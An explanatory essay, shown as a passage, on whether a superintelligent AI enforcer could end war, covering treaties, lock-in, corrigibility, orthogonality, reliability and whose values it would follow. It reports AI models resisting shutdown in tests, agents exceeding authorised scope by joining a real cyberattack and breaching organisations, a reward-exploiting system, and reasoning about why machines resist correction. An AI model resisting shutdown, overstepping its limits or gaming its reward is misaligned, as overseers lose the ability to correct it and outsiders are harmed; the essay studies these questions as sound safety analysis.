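The proposal leaves ordinary murders to states, so it wouldn't end all violence. If the watchman had existed in time to stop the war in Ukraine, it would have prevented about 39% of the deaths from armed conflict in 2025. Another 31% came from one-sided violence, and some of those killings, such as the massacres in El Fasher, would presumably count as genocide or something close to it. It's unclear whether the watchman's job would cover the remaining 30%, which were mostly in civil wars and fights between armed groups. It wouldn't be responsible for preventing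 accidental deaths, which are far more numerous.

### What it would take to stop an invasion

In the proposal's example, Russia plans to invade Poland. The watchman sees the preparations and tells Russia that the attack will fail because the watchman is far more powerful. If Russia attacks anyway, the watchman destroys Russia's weapons without injuring anyone.

We can work out how far Russia would have to believe the warning. Suppose conquest is worth 100 units to Russia's leaders, and they would have an 80% chance of success if the watchman did nothing. Fighting costs them 20 units, and losing their weapons would cost another 50. If they think the watchman will act, and succeed, with probability *q*, the attack is worth

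80(1 − *q*) − 20 − 50*q* = 60 − 130*q*.

This is negative when *q* is above about 46%, so the warning can work even if the leaders have serious doubts. But if they would lose 30 units by backing down, perhaps because their generals would remove them, *q* must be above about 69%. Leaders who expected to lose everything by backing down might attack at almost any odds. The watchman would then have to stop the invasion rather than rely on the warning.

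Information is the easiest requirement to meet. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian forces around Ukraine for months before the 2022 invasion. Telling an invasion from an exercise is harder. If the AI strikes too early, it may destroy the weapons of a country that wasn't going to attack, and if it waits until troops cross the border, people may die.

Weapons are a bigger problem. Software alone can't stop a tank that has no network connection, so the watchman needs drones, missiles or better weapons. The researcher suggests that the powers that build the watchman could supply its forces at first. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI-enabled cyberweapons and drones could give a state sweeping advantages without removing a rival's nuclear deterrent. Russia has about 1,700 long-range nuclear warheads deployed. If the watchman could disable 99% of them, Russia would still have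 17 and could threaten to use them unless the watchman stood aside. To enforce peace among nuclear powers, the watchman would have to disarm them beforehand or be able to stop practically every warhead.

The threat also works only if countries trust the watchman's strength and impartiality. Russia has to believe that the watchman can win, and a public test against empty vehicles might persuade it. But the test could also show Russia how to protect its weapons, much as Japan in 1904 couldn't prove its strength without revealing its plans. Poland has to trust the watchman too, or it will keep a large army, which Russia may see as a threat.

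### Why would states agree?

Powerful states rarely give up the right to use force. According to the proposal, they would all gain so much from avoiding catastrophe that many different compromises would be better than none, and AI could help to find one. Its model is the US Constitution, whose drafters compromised over the slave trade because the states badly wanted a union. That example is less encouraging because the union fought a civil war over slavery 74 years after the drafters met, and at least 620,000 soldiers died.

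The post acknowledges that China might join only if the watchman's duties excluded Taiwan. That would be a very large exception, because Taiwan is probably the most likely cause of a war between the two main signatories. The people of Taiwan would not get the protection promised to everyone else, and they might have no say in the decision.

One country could instead build the enforcer without its rivals' agreement. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state with a decisive lead could stop all other AI programs by force, while promising not to interfere in other countries' affairs and sharing the benefits of superintelligence. Rivals who saw this coming would have the reason for preventive war that Fearon's model describes. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) discusses a related problem from Kant's writings, that a "state of states" set up by coercion could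 become despotic.

Even a government willing to sign would lose bargaining power if it could otherwise threaten war. Suppose B holds a disputed province, and A would have a 70% chance of winning it in a war in which each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the province's value. War is then worth 60% of the province to A, so A can demand at least that much in negotiations. Once the AI forbids war, A can no longer make that threat and B can keep the whole province. A therefore has no reason to sign unless the treaty first gives it a share of about 60% or more.

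One commenter pointed out that this undermines the plan to leave difficult questions until later. On Earth, the fallback when governments can't agree could be today's borders and property, with war ruled out. But nobody owns the resources of space, so governments would have to decide on a fallback there in advance. Each would compare that fallback with what it could expect to win without a watchman.

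Another commenter doubted that an AI was needed, since governments could already threaten a nuclear attack on anyone who broke a treaty. But few people would believe that threat, because carrying it out would probably bring retaliation. A threat from an AI that could punish an invader easily, and without killing anyone, would be more believable.

### Would it freeze the world as it is?

An AI that stopped every invasion would also protect governments that kill their own people. In 1979, a Vietnamese invasion ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killings in Cambodia. In a similar case, the AI would have to stop the invasion, stop the killings itself, or choose between the two governments. It would face a similar choice if a persecuted region tried to secede and asked neighbouring countries for help.

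Lock-in is a situation that nobody can change any more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes several ways in which AI could produce it. A regime could copy its values into AI systems that always stay loyal, use reliable lie detectors on its officials, and make binding commitments with no end date. A world government would also have no rival states to overtake it, so its constitution could last for an extremely long time.

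The night-watchman proposal is meant to avoid this by keeping the machine's role small and leaving big decisions to a later, wiser generation. It would let countries form a world government, provided nobody forced them to. Koenig-Archibugi, who argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that political unification need not bring tyranny, would presumably like that possibility. But deciding who may use force is already one of the biggest political decisions, and the watchman's builders would make it for everyone who came after them.

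The amendment rule is meant to keep that decision open, but it may not work. If a sensible change needed the agreement of five major powers, and each independently had a 70% chance of agreeing, it would pass only 17% of the time. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block amendments to the UN Charter, which hasn't changed since 1973 and still lists the Soviet Union as a permanent member. An easier rule could let a temporary alliance turn the AI against everyone else.

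### Who could check it?

The builders could inspect the enforcing AI before switching it on, but inspection can miss things, and whoever controlled its training would have a strong temptation to cheat. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that, in the extreme, one person could have millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. Building the AI jointly reduces that danger as long as the builders don't conspire. Even then, the AI might not stay obedient, and there might be nobody strong enough to correct it.

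AI inspectors may be able to search widely for weapons while intruding less than human inspectors would. A person who searches a laboratory for biological weapons can't forget the trade secrets and private messages he sees there. A commenter on the proposal suggested that an AI could report only on weapons and then have its memory wiped. Another commenter replied that governments tend to find new uses for a surveillance system once it exists. Wiping the memory helps only if people can verify that nobody kept a copy.

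### Is a kind master still a master?

Some philosophers think an AI with the power to enforce peace would wrong us even if it worked perfectly and never abused that power. According to Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices and they can't control that power, even if it is never used. For example, a horse whose rider lets it wander is still under the rider's control. Robert Sparrow applies this theory to AI and concludes that a friendly superintelligence would make us something like its pets.

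Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also apply to an all-powerful and perfectly good God, who could interfere with us and whom we couldn't overthrow. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow should therefore hope that no such God exists, which many people would find hard to accept.

Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, then questions whether we should want to be completely free. He imagines that humanity becomes corrupt and decides to destroy every other civilisation in the galaxy. An AI that could never act against our interests would let us do it, so it seems better to have one that could overrule us and would step in. He compares this with parents, who rightly have power over their children, and says we should want as much freedom as possible while still allowing someone to interfere for the right reasons. He isn't confident that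 an AI would be the right kind of agent to have that power.

*There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”* (Koutsakis and Giannakaki, 2024) calls the idea that an AI could rightly dominate us highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. The comparison with parents is also weak in one respect, because children grow up and leave home. Goertzel's 200-year limit is meant to copy that, but the Nanny would stay in charge until it handed over power.

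Luck's argument shows that some domination may be worth accepting, but that domination is still a loss. People are already dominated, however. Poland borders Russia, which could destroy it with nuclear weapons, and a citizen of a dictatorship has no control over the police. A watchman that protected Poland from Russia would end one form of domination but introduce another. On Pettit's view, this would be a clear gain only if ordinary people had some control over the watchman, but the amendment rule gives control only to the major powers.

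### Several systems that check one another

The usual alternative is to have many powerful AI systems, so that no single one can rule. Competition might protect people even from selfish systems. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) compares a superintelligence that has humans trapped to one that must compete with rivals for what humans produce. It draws on the economist Mancur Olson's models of predatory government, in which a ruler with a secure hold on his subjects limits his taxes because he profits from their prosperity. People are better protected if they can leave. But both protections depend on human work being valuable, and a superintelligence might have little use for it.

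Having several systems also reduces the risk of failure, provided they are really different. Suppose each of three has a 5% chance of going bad, and two good ones can restrain a bad one. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two go bad is about 0.7%. If all three would go bad together because their developers used the same methods, the chance is 5%, the same as for one system.

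The night-watchman proposal includes a version in which a Chinese watchman oversees the United States and its allies, while an American one oversees everyone else. Neither country would have to trust its rival's machine to protect it. But if China invaded Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop the invasion and the Chinese watchman might try to block that intervention, which could lead to a war between superintelligences. The UN Security Council has a milder form of this problem. In February 2022, Russia used its veto to block a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine.

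A commenter suggested giving each watchman a separate territory and letting people move to the one they preferred. This would preserve variety and let people escape bad rule, but peace between the territories would still depend on deterrence. If deterrence had a 0.5% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 39% chance of failing within a century. This arrangement could be a great improvement on the past, but it would not end war.

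In another version, one system decides when to intervene, a second checks that the decision is within the rules, and a third carries it out. The three together would still be a singleton, since Bostrom's definition allows for internal divisions. They could eliminate war if no system, and no country backing one, could hope to win a fight against the rest. People would then have to rely on the systems to restrain one another, because nobody outside would have the power to restrain them.

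## Could people keep such a system under control?

If nobody could overrule the enforcer, its builders would have to give it the right goals at the start or keep some way of correcting it later. A system could meet either of these aims without meeting the other.

### Obeying people and sharing their aims

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. One car takes the order literally and stops in the middle of the motorway. A second interprets it sensibly and pulls over at the first safe place. A third, which shares the passenger's aims, guesses that he needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. A fourth takes him to the gym without waiting for an order, because it thinks he needs the exercise. Each car relies more on its own judgement than the one before and leaves the passenger with less control.

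An obedient superintelligence would mostly be enough to prevent accidents, because hardly anyone wants them. But it would keep the peace only while its owner wanted peace, and every owner eventually dies or loses office. So a lasting end to war needs either a system that keeps to peaceful aims whoever is in charge, or institutions that reliably block bad orders.

Shared aims are harder to check than obedience. If the builders got the aims slightly wrong, they would want to fix them, so it makes sense to insist that the machine accept correction until there is good reason to trust its judgement. Obedience can still conflict with shared aims, because a machine that always accepts shutdown will accept it from a dictator who has seized the controls. But a machine built to refuse bad orders may also refuse good ones by mistake.

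### Why a machine might resist correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite having reasons not to. It would tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or switch it off, and it wouldn't deceive its programmers. If its off switch broke, it would repair the switch or at least report the fault, and any machines it built would be corrigible too. The philosopher Elliott Thornley also requires it to pursue its goals competently when nobody is trying to correct it, because a machine that switched itself off at every opportunity would be safe but nobody would use it.

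A machine's reasons not to cooperate come from having a goal, since it can rarely finish a task after somebody switches it off or gives it a different one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that very different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and keeping its goals unchanged. The system doesn't need to fear death to resist being switched off. In the murder pill thought experiment, Gandhi similarly refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he doesn't want people to be killed. A system with bad goals would have the same reason to protect them.

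An obvious remedy is to reward the AI for shutting down, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose an AI expects 100 points for finishing its task, and there is a 30% chance that people will switch it off first. Disabling the switch would take effort that lowers its score by 5 points. If shutdown earns nothing, leaving the switch alone is worth 70 points on average and disabling it is worth 95, so the AI disables it. If shutdown earns 150 points, leaving the switch alone is worth 115, but frightening people into pressing it is worth 150. Soares and colleagues prove that in their model, too small a reward can make the AI resist shutdown and too large a reward can make it seek shutdown, perhaps by doing harm on purpose. With a reward of 100 points, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to spend effort repairing a broken switch.

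Penalties for deception don't solve the problem either. Soares and colleagues think such penalties give the AI a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

Another approach is to make the AI unsure what people want. Suppose it thinks its plan has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Going ahead is worth 2 units on average, but letting a well-informed person veto the plan if it is harmful raises the average to 6, so the AI leaves its off switch alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that this result, known as the Off-Switch Game, depends on the AI already trying to do what the person wants, which is an unsolved problem. Soares and colleagues describe a machine that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would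 still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

*Corrigibility Transformation* offers a method for modifying any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts updates, and claims that the method meets most of Soares and colleagues' requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all of them across a class of problems in which the AI can, among other things, tamper with its own reward. It proposes several separate goals in strict order of priority, with deference to people above the task. These are real theoretical advances, but developers would still have to make sure that a large trained model had the goals described in the proofs.

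In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the case for expecting a machine to resist being switched off is incomplete. A machine can have many goals, and one that cares about people's wishes as well as its task might prefer to let them switch it off. Many goals would also be much harder to achieve if humanity died out, so a machine about to cause a catastrophe might have good reasons of its own to stop.

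Tests of whether AI models allow themselves to be shut down have given mixed results. Thorstad describes a study of thirteen models by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that either giving clearer instructions or explaining the reason for the shutdown eliminated resistance in the three models they tested. Thorstad concludes that the study provides little evidence about catastrophes, since the models were only solving maths problems. For the same reason, low resistance in these tests is only limited reassurance, because a machine that resisted only when the stakes were high would have passed.

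### Would a more intelligent machine be kinder?

A system's willingness to accept correction would matter less if intelligence also made it kind. People who reason well in general should also reason well about ethics. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis. A superintelligence might therefore understand ethics better than any human.

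Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a system's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, so a brilliant machine could in principle have a trivial or terrible one. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal, and that skill works for any goal. His best-known example is a superintelligence that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible.

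Dung accepts that such a machine might write the world's best ethics papers. It still wouldn't act on them, because it doesn't care about morality, and adopting a better goal would mean fewer paperclips. People reconsider their deepest goals, which seems to count against this. Dung replies that people don't give up basic drives such as eating and breathing, and that machines may differ from people.

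A more philosophical argument starts from the view that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. If there are moral truths and a superintelligence knows them, it seems to follow that it must want to be good. Dung answers that the view only defines what counts as a sincere moral judgement. A machine could still say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and the view would imply only that it wasn't sincere.

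Dung also finds some support for the orthogonality thesis in how engineers train AI. They can train a system to maximise almost any score, and systems often exploit flaws in the score. One system learned to steer in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Nobody knows whether training on almost any score could also produce the far wider abilities of a superintelligence.

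But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns that an unfriendly AI isn't likely just because it's possible. Bostrom claims only that most combinations of goals and intelligence are logically possible. Developers don't choose goals at random, and language models learn from human writing, which is full of moral judgements. A kind superintelligence may even be more likely than an unfriendly one. Its kindness would have to come from its training, though, because intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

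### Is control provably impossible?

Yampolskiy thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. One of his arguments is that no machine can obey the order "Disobey!", since obeying it means disobeying. This shows that a machine can't obey every possible order, but people wouldn't need to give that one.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, makes a more serious argument that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it would harm people. The argument relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a perfect harm detector existed. Someone could take any harmless program, add an instruction to harm people as soon as it finished, and run the detector on the result. The detector would predict harm if the original program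 eventually stops, and no harm if it runs for ever. It would therefore solve the problem Turing proved no program can solve, so it can't exist.

The proof shows that no detector can be right about every possible program, but people may still be able to prove that one carefully designed program is safe. For example, a program that only counts to ten will clearly stop. In 2009, engineers finished a proof that seL4, the core of a small operating system, did what its specification required. They had designed its roughly 8,700 lines of code with the proof in mind. Governments could likewise require a proof of safety before anyone runs a superintelligence, though they would then reject some safe machines that came without a proof.

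Proving mathematically that an AI system is safe is a long way from being practical. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the billions of numbers in a large AI model, and people understand only part of what those numbers do. Nobody has found a way to state "does not harm people" precisely enough for a proof. In practice, developers rely on testing, which can find failures but can't show that there are none left.

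Yampolskiy also argues that the builders bear the burden of proof, because nobody has shown that control is possible. The lack of proof is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

### Would a selfish machine keep the peace?

If people could not control a superintelligence and it was not kind, self-interest might still lead it to treat them well, provided it profited from their prosperity. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson works out how patient a superintelligence would have to be to tax people instead of robbing them.

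Suppose it could seize goods worth 100 units this year, after which its ruined subjects would yield only 10 units a year. Or it could tax them 40 units every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, taxing is at least as good when

δ(100 − 10) ≥ 100 − 40,

which means that δ has to be at least two thirds. Thompson expects a machine that can make backups of itself to be very patient, so it would probably choose the tax. It would also have a reason to prevent wars among its subjects, since wars would reduce its income.

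Even a machine with no long-term stake might pay people in advance, because it can't steal what they haven't made yet. In Thompson's model, people suffer the worst outcome only if they can't punish the machine, can't escape to a rival, and the machine gives little weight to the future. Some designers want to make AI short-sighted so that it won't resist shutdown, but a short-sighted machine that escaped their control would be more likely to plunder.

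But if the machine could use people's land and energy to make 50 units a year by itself, taxing them for 40 would be a poor choice, and a patient machine would have even more reason to get rid of them. Thompson answers that the machine might leave simple work to people because its own time is worth more elsewhere. But their work might still be worth less than it costs to keep them alive. Horses could still pull ploughs after the tractor arrived, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from roughly 26 million around 1918 to about 3 million in 1960.

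Thompson accepts that a machine might enslave people and argues only that it would avoid cruelty that made them less productive. War and fatal accidents could become rare under such a machine, but few people who hope for a friendly superintelligence would consider that a success.

### How alignment stood in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems did useful work for hundreds of millions of people and usually did what they were asked. Researchers had also made progress in repairing systems that didn't. In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated AI researchers could mitigate some alignment failures. If that approach keeps working, safety research could speed up along with AI, which would weaken the argument that an early superintelligence leaves too little time for safety work. But people would also have to trust the automated researchers, and fixing known failures doesn't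 rule out hidden ones.

Developers also rate the risks of their own systems. In 2025, Anthropic judged that the risk of Claude Opus 4 causing a catastrophe by acting on its own was very low but not negligible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale. Unlike Anthropic's judgment, which was about likelihood, OpenAI's rating describes how much damage a model could do if it, or someone using it, tried. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, and in September both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies.

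Several models went beyond what people had authorised. METR, which investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. In July, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

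*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), from The Next Web, describes an experiment by Britain's AI Security Institute on an early version of Astra with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside the exercise, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may not have been more willing to break the rules, since a more capable model will also complete more of the attacks it starts, but that makes little difference to the people attacked.

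In September, another OpenAI agent got past limits on its internet access during training, and the company said it would pause other training and most other use of its most capable models. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

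These incidents don't show that the models wanted power or meant to harm anyone. Most happened in tests that encouraged hacking, and people stopped the systems involved. The shelving shows that a company may hold back a valuable product when its own tests go badly. But OpenAI didn't identify its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. With a superintelligence, a week could be too long. The July attack involved hundreds of agents working together, so running many copies of a model may not provide the independent checks that a safe group of enforcers would need.

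### What counts as reliable enough?

Even a well-behaved enforcer would have to stay that way for as long as people wanted peace. If it has the same chance *f* of failing catastrophically each year, and each year is independent, the chance that it survives *n* years without such a failure is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of catastrophic failure | No failure in 50 years | No failure in 100 years |
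|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 99% |

A 1% yearly risk adds up to about a two-in-five chance of catastrophe within 50 years. Testing can't easily confirm a much lower risk. Showing that the yearly risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a failure, by the same rule used to calculate how many miles a driverless car must drive to be proven safe. Running 3,000 copies for one year would be a poor substitute, because they might all share a fault that appears only in the second year.

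Yampolskiy calls a superintelligence that never fails a "perpetual safety machine", by analogy with perpetual motion. But people could have a good chance of lasting safety even if the risk of failure is never zero, as long as it keeps falling. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years, the chance that the system never fails is about 86%.

Corrigibility, or the system's willingness to accept correction, would also help. If people could catch and correct nine out of ten failures in time, a system with a 1% chance of failing each year would have only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. However, in some of the worst failures, the system would stop accepting correction.

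### What risk would be worth taking?

Bostrom argues in his 2026 paper that people alive today might gain from launching superintelligence even at a very high risk of extinction, because without it they will all die anyway. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence, or about 1,400 if it succeeds and reverses ageing. Let *x* be the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone. Life expectancy rises if

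(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing 40 by 1,400 gives about 0.029, so the chance of success has to be above 2.9%. The risk *x* can therefore be as high as about 97%.

If the death rate is *m*₀ now and would be *m*₁ after a successful launch, the limit is

*x* < 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀.

The 97% figure in Bostrom's example depends on a medical breakthrough, because almost all of the gain comes from ending ageing. War, terrorism and accidents cause only 5% to 6% of deaths. If superintelligence ended all three but not ageing or disease, the death rate would fall by 5% to 6%, and the highest acceptable risk would be the same percentage. The true limit might be somewhat higher, because people who die in wars and road crashes are often young.

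The limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Bostrom's later models include a 3% yearly discount on future life, which would lower the simple model's limit from 97% to about 44%. He also allows for people who value each extra century less than the one before. Someone who thought 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would accept a risk of at most 50%.

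In another of his models, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls each year by 5% of its level the year before. The best time to launch is then in about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Average life expectancy with that delay is about 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. After that, the expected loss from people dying before the launch is greater than the gain in the chance of survival from another year of research.

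This timing model probably overstates how many people would die during a delay of a few years. It assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which corresponds to an average of 40 more years of life at a constant death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual figure is about 0.8%, because many people are young and most deaths come later in life. The lower death rate strengthens the case for waiting longer.

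In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström makes the more basic objection that Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today and leaves out the billions who might live later. He also doubts that most people share the preferences in the model. He expects that many, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks nobody should take such a risk without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

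The calculation also treats very different disasters as equal. A 97% chance that everyone dies has the same effect on life expectancy as the certain death of 97% of people. Most people would be horrified by a plan to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. But that plan, unlike extinction, would at least leave survivors who could have children.

Bostrom states some of these limits himself. He considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. In 2003 he argued that if future people count too, even a very long delay could be worthwhile to make extinction less likely. He also notes that the old and the sick have less to lose from an early launch than the young and healthy. He does not treat the 97% figure as a policy recommendation, and his models leave out much that matters to a real decision, including how governments might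 misuse a pause.

His tentative advice is to move quickly towards highly capable AI and then be ready to pause before using it fully. In many of his models, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years, because researchers learn fastest once they have the actual system to study. But they can pause then only if the system stays under their control while they study it and no rival is about to launch one first.

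## Whose values would it follow, and how much freedom would safety cost?

Somebody would have to choose a superintelligence's goals, even if it did exactly what its builders intended. Preventing all accidental deaths sounds like a goal everyone could support.

### One instruction and its exceptions

Taken literally, an instruction to end accidental death lets the machine confine everyone to padded rooms, since people who never drive, swim, climb or cook seldom die by accident. It also lets the machine stop anyone from having children, because accidental deaths would end once no people were left. The instruction gives no weight to freedom. In Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots guard people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do, and operate on the brains of those who are unhappy about it.

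Confinement would be a bad bargain even for someone who cared a lot about living longer. Accidents kill 3.16 million of the world's 8.2 billion people each year, or about one person in 2,600. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, preventing every accident would add an average of

40 × 365 / 2,600 ≈ 5.6 days

of life per person for each year of confinement. Anyone who would give up a week of life to avoid a year in a padded room is better off with the accidents.

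So the instruction needs exceptions, starting with one for consent. A climber who understands the danger should be free to climb. But the machine then needs a way to tell whether consent is real, which is hard when a drunk man insists on swimming or a miner accepts a dangerous job because his family needs the money.

Consent alone can't settle which risks to allow in sport. A climber's fall can also kill the people who come to rescue him. Most countries let two boxers risk brain damage but wouldn't let them fight to the death, even if both agreed. A machine that drew the line in the same place would need some idea of what sport is for.

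Travel endangers people who never agreed to the risk. At the American rate of 1.42 deaths per 100 million miles, a ten-mile drive to a party has about a one-in-7-million chance of killing somebody. A superintelligence would have to decide whether the party is worth that risk. Driverless cars would make the risk smaller, but the superintelligence would still have to decide whether to allow it.

Children can't give informed consent to risk, yet a child who never climbs a tree or walks to school alone may grow up worse at judging danger. Parents disagree about how much risk is right, so the machine would have to act on some view of what childhood is for and how much parents may decide. A similar problem arises with an old woman who would rather risk a fall at home than live safely in an institution.

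By now the instruction is to prevent accidental deaths unless a competent adult has freely accepted the risk, the risk is a fair exchange for ordinary life, or a child needs to take it to grow up. Defining "competent", "freely", "fair" and "needs" would require most of a theory of how to live.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued against building a machine around any short list of moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so a machine that followed ten good principles would ignore everything they left out. It might protect people from harm by restricting their liberty. He proposed that the machine instead work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those wishes agree. This proposal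 is usually called CEV.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B would go against his decision but respect what Yudkowsky calls his volition.

In a harder example, Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The machine reads Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. It concludes that, by Fred's own standards, he doesn't want Steve dead.

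If many motives for war are like Fred's, CEV might resolve conflicts that bargaining can't. Lebow attributed about a tenth of the motives for war to revenge, and some of the desire for revenge might fade if people understood themselves better. However, some hatreds might survive any amount of reflection, and nobody can yet test whether they would.

One of Yudkowsky's two main reasons for the proposal was that the programmers might be wrong about morality. In his later account of the idea, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence. They might have told it to aim for glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants could have been stuck with that goal. CEV is meant to let values change as people learn more, without assuming where the change will lead.

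His other reason is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the first machine. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superintelligence but fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an American atheist doing the same job. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he wouldn't. The best advice he might accept is to include everyone's wishes and let people's better selves decide, so they should follow it themselves.

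This could make a race less dangerous, because rivals might accept a fair procedure before anyone knows its result. Arbital compares such rivals to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on how to measure it. The agreement becomes harder to keep once someone can predict the result. It also requires the moral humility that Yudkowsky gives his imaginary terrorists, which a government confident of winning the race may lack.

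### When the idealised wishes conflict

In Yudkowsky's original sketch of CEV, a strong and consistent wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about, so ruling out nuclear war would presumably be easier than moving everyone into safer houses. He wasn't sure that these rules belonged in the machine's first version, which might be rewritten anyway to match people's idealised wishes.

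Where people want different things, the superintelligence should mostly leave things alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want protection from a machine that turns people into paperclips, but they wouldn't agree on pizza toppings, so the superintelligence should provide that protection and let people choose their own pizza. If people turned out to agree on almost nothing, Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely.

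*The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* cautions against hoping for universal moral agreement. One reply, in the forum discussion *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, is that people mostly care about how their own lives go. With the resources of a whole universe, different groups could live in different ways. That would settle many disputes, but it works less well for Jerusalem than for differences of taste. Two groups that each want to govern the same city have wishes about each other, which a second planet wouldn't satisfy.

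Yudkowsky worried most that only a minority of people might turn out kind after all that reflection. If only 20% did, the other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, because the rule would not hurt the people approving it. He considered adding a bill of rights to prevent this, but decided that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard was an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who would look at the outcome before launch and approve or reject it.

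A small group could also exploit the way the machine combines conflicting wishes. In a method that Bostrom suggested for settling moral uncertainty, delegates negotiate, and if they fail, a random delegate becomes dictator. A note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting the danger of using this for CEV. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, which is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If the talks fail, the expected value for everyone else is

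0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. They would therefore let the 1% have the entire future in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out the random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement CEV.

He now considers CEV far too difficult for a first superintelligence, and thinks the first one should do a narrower task. So a machine that stopped wars in the next few decades would probably follow simpler instructions, which its builders would have to choose.

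### Negotiated rules and personal wishes

Those builders could negotiate rules with other governments, as in the night-watchman proposal, or let each machine serve its own user. If two groups claim the same town and each has a machine that follows its wishes, both get better advice on how to win. A treaty would probably give more to the group that could have won a war, but both groups could read it and know what they had agreed to. CEV might give a fairer answer, or none, and neither group could check whether the machine had correctly worked out what that group would want.

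Following each user's wishes works best when a choice affects only that user, such as whether a chatbot tells jokes. A driverless car's choices also affect other people. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), found that most people approved of driverless cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in one that always protected its passengers. If every car did what its owner wanted, most owners would consider the result less moral.

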